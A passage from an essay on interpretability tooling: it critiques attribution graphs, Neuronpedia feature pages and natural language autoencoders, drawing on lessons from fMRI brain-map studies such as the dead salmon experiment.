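The comparison rather favoured WASD, because it searches for features that do well on this measure, while circuit-tracer ranks them by their contribution on one prompt. WASD also holds each feature at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation. On the film reviews it needed only 1.5 features on average, and one or two features at that strength may force a particular word. Yu and colleagues recognise this risk, and say they chose the multiplier by searching for the value that worked best. They tuned the strength of circuit-tracer's features too, so the result is still a useful warning that a graph's top few nodes are often not enough to determine the answer.

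The WASD paper tested stability by adding a neutral phrase to the start of each prompt and measuring how much the set of chosen features changed. Its measure divides the number of features in only one of the two sets by the number in either, so two sets of three that share two features score 2/4, or 0.5. For film reviews, the average was 0.052 for circuit-tracer's top ten features and 0.048 for WASD, a gap far smaller than the reported spread of either figure. Circuit-tracer's top features therefore mostly stayed the same on these prompts, although the paper's introduction calls attribution graphs "highly unstable under minor input perturbations". The top features changed more on the factual sentences, with averages of 0.21 to 0.26.

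### What the tools make easy

Three of the six papers study Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. It was the first model for which Neuronpedia offered graphs on demand, and the only one Hanna and colleagues could offer in Google's free Colab notebooks, which have too little memory for the others. Researchers who wanted a different kind of model had to do much more work. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders for all 34 layers of their model on 360,000 examples. Mazur and colleagues used 32 transcoders of their own, and each graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU.

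The tools probably influence which models people study. But a group with little money would choose a small open model anyway, and the two image papers show that researchers can study models the tools don't support if they are willing to pay for it.

Some of the apparent steering comes from the method rather than the viewer, so a different viewer wouldn't remove it. Circuit-tracer explains behaviour that a single next token can express, and long prompts make its graphs unwieldy. It therefore suits a question about a capital city but not a refusal that develops over a paragraph. Hanna and colleagues note that earlier case studies had looked at refusals, jailbreaks and unfaithful written reasoning, but that no one had studied them systematically with circuits.

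The viewer determines how a feature appears. To add new transcoders to circuit-tracer, a researcher uploads the weights and a file specifying which parts of the model the transcoders read from and write to. The researcher must also compute the maximally activating examples for every feature and upload them in Neuronpedia's format. Every feature therefore comes with a list of its top passages, whether or not those are the best evidence about it. A researcher who has measured how often a feature misses relevant text has to publish that result elsewhere.

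This format works badly for images. Yang and colleagues could read the text tokens on which a feature was active, but image tokens mean nothing to a reader, so they had to add heat maps of the image regions behind each of the 256 image tokens. Mazur and colleagues had 1,024 image positions and a typical graph had about 10,000 nodes as a result, so they summed each feature's effects across positions. They warn that summing can hide effects that cancel out, since a feature that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another would seem to do nothing.

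Working outside the standard tools also let Mazur and colleagues build graphs that can explain why a feature was inactive, which standard graphs can't. Their graphs trace back from a chosen feature's value before its activation function is applied, instead of from an output. That value exists even when the feature is off.

Reporting practice varies more than the format does. Mazur and colleagues describe how they searched. They inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. For ten experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which one came from the intervention. Five of these experiments had three annotators each, and their agreement was fairly high (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). One experiment tried to correct the model's tendency to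 give an object its usual colour. Intervening on features from the graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than intervening on the same number of features chosen because they were active at the same time.

Yang and colleagues describe their circuits as "genuine causal mechanisms", a much stronger claim than their method supports. They intervened on a version of Gemma whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, and judged the results by reading them. This test can show that the replacement model responds as the circuit predicts, but not whether the original Gemma would.

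A tidy graph can also mislead when its neurons were chosen by topic. In a side study of distress in Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski had a language model keep only the candidate neurons that seemed to be about apology or distress. Every circuit found this way will look like a distress circuit, so its labels can't count as evidence that the model represents distress. The filter is still a reasonable way to find relevant neurons quickly.

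Researchers who use the software can still run controls, but it doesn't prompt them to. Hanna's paper on the library has no random-feature control, while his later study of planning, with Ameisen, has several.

Automation may change which graphs people see. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and asked a language model to flag the interesting ones for human review. This still selects for interesting graphs, but the total is known, so a reader could work out how rare the interesting ones are.

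### Brain maps as a precedent

Neuroscientists have used a shared image format, the functional MRI brain map, for decades and have studied how it misleads. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Software divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tests each one for a difference between two conditions. It then colours the voxels that pass a statistical threshold, producing the familiar image of a grey brain with a few bright patches.

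In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and asking it what the people were feeling. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels counted as active, including a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no active voxels, even at much looser thresholds.

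Every major software package already offered the correction. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked five journals and found that 347 of 490 relevant papers from 2008 (71 per cent) had used it. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. If interpretability follows the same course, adding a random-feature control to circuit-tracer would help less than having reviewers who expect to see one.

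The multiple-comparisons problem in the dead salmon fMRI study also affects anyone who searches a dictionary for a feature that correlates with a concept. The Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma-2-2B have about 426,000 features. At an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.001, around 426 of them would pass by chance, each with its own Neuronpedia page.

In a second study, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same scans. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their choices substantially affected their conclusions. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, 84 per cent of teams answered yes to one hypothesis, and between 22 and 37 per cent answered yes to each of five others. A reader's impression would therefore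 have depended heavily on which team's paper they read.

Part of that disagreement may come from how the maps are drawn. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that a result just below the threshold looks the same as no result, so two teams with nearly identical numbers can publish very different maps. They cite a reanalysis in which the 70 teams' results looked more consistent once the maps included values below the threshold.

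Taylor and colleagues give an example from an attention task. The usual thresholded map shows one bright patch on the right side of the brain, which suggests that the left side played no part in the task. The full data show a weaker response in the matching place on the left. They also constructed four sets of possible results that give the same thresholded map. One has similar activity on both sides, one has opposite activity, one has activity on only one side, and one looks like noise. They propose keeping the bright patches and fading everything else with the square of the statistic, so that a voxel at half the threshold has a quarter of the full opacity.

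Pruned attribution graphs have the same weakness, because a node just below the threshold disappears as completely as one with no influence. The viewer's slider can't bring these nodes back. In the circuit-tracer library, the user sets a threshold when creating the graph files, and the slider can only remove more nodes. A reader who wants to see what the author discarded has to generate the graph again. Showing the discarded features as pale nodes would help, though thousands of them could make the graph unreadable. A brain map doesn't have this problem, since every voxel already has a fixed position.

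Later studies can also combine full results. Because the 70 teams had to submit maps without a threshold, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* could combine the maps of 55 teams. A similar project for attribution graphs could give many groups the same model and prompt, ask each whether the model identifies the state before the capital, and collect their unpruned graphs.

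### Where the comparison fails

The problem in the salmon study was noise. A scanner's readings vary from moment to moment, and a simple statistical correction allows for this. A language model, by contrast, gives essentially the same activations each time it runs on the same prompt. Anyone who regenerates the Dallas graph with the same settings should therefore get the same arrows, but this isn't evidence that the "Texas" label is right.

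*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks and reaches a similar view. In its main example, a language model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and parts of its activity correlate with whether the review is positive, at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons. Correction removes this result. The harder cases are effects that clearly beat chance but are no larger than those in a random network, such as the convincing feature labels that Heap and colleagues got from untrained models.

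The paper therefore recommends comparing each finding with an artificial alternative. Researchers can randomise all of a network's weights, reset a single block, rotate its internal representations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. These controls are easy to make and better than those available to neuroscientists, who can't build an otherwise identical brain that has learned nothing.

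Even with good controls, several explanations may fit equally well, and a corrected threshold would not solve this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. The first, which mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, is that many descriptions match the same data. The remedy is to restrict which descriptions are acceptable, for example by requiring them to be simple. The second, which mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, is that the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. The remedy is to use more targeted interventions.

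Brain maps also have shared coordinates, so two human brain studies can compare results at the same location. Bennett and colleagues say they skipped aligning their data to a standard atlas because none exists for the Atlantic salmon. Feature dictionaries also lack a standard atlas, so a feature number in one dictionary doesn't identify the same feature in another.

Neuronpedia resembles a scientific atlas in one respect. In *Objectivity*, the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison argue that atlases train their users' eyes as well as recording specimens. Similarly, someone who has browsed hundreds of feature pages will expect a feature to have a theme and a short label, and may accept a label that the passages only partly support. The comparison is limited because atlas makers choose their specimens, whereas a dictionary's pages cover good and bad features alike.

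### Pages that show a sentence

Neuronpedia now features three newer viewers from Anthropic. HeadVis, the one closest to a feature dashboard, lets readers browse attention heads, so they can still look at examples and disagree with a label.

The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues, is more abstract. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one part of a model would change if a number in an earlier part changed slightly. Attribution graphs use these sensitivities to calculate edges, and the lens, as its name suggests, uses them to examine a model's internal states. Neuronpedia presents it as revealing a "global workspace", an idea from cognitive science in which many separate processes share access to the same information. Readers have to trust that sensitivities to small changes fairly indicate how the model uses the whole state, and that "workspace" is the right name for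 the pattern.

Natural language autoencoders differ most from the feature dashboard. Neuronpedia says they "Translate a Model's Internal Thoughts Into Text". The name implies that they encode activations as text, instead of a sparse autoencoder's list of features, and then reconstruct the activations from that text. A visitor gets a sentence about what the model is representing, which is far easier to read than 20 passages with coloured tokens.

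But the passages let readers catch mistakes. Anyone could see that the label about people who train others was wrong, because one of the passages underneath was about running shoes. When a sentence appears on its own, readers have to trust that it describes the activations and not just the prompt, that it leaves out nothing important, and that its words have their usual meanings.

Accurate rebuilding would not guarantee the last of these. Suppose one network writes "a calm afternoon" whenever the model represents Texas and "a rainy morning" whenever it represents California, and a second network has learned to turn these phrases back into the right activations. The rebuilding is perfect, but the phrases would mislead a human reader. Training might discourage such codes, for instance by starting from networks that already write ordinary English, but a low reconstruction error can't rule them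 out. Fluency doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists explanations written by language models among the methods that often misdescribe the computation, since many plausible stories can fit the same behaviour.

A researcher could test a sentence, but not a list of passages, by editing it and rebuilding the activations from the edited version. In the sentence for the Dallas prompt, they could change "Texas" to "California" and put the rebuilt activations back into the model. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", and unrelated edits of the same size leave it at "Austin", then "Texas" meant roughly what a reader would think it did.
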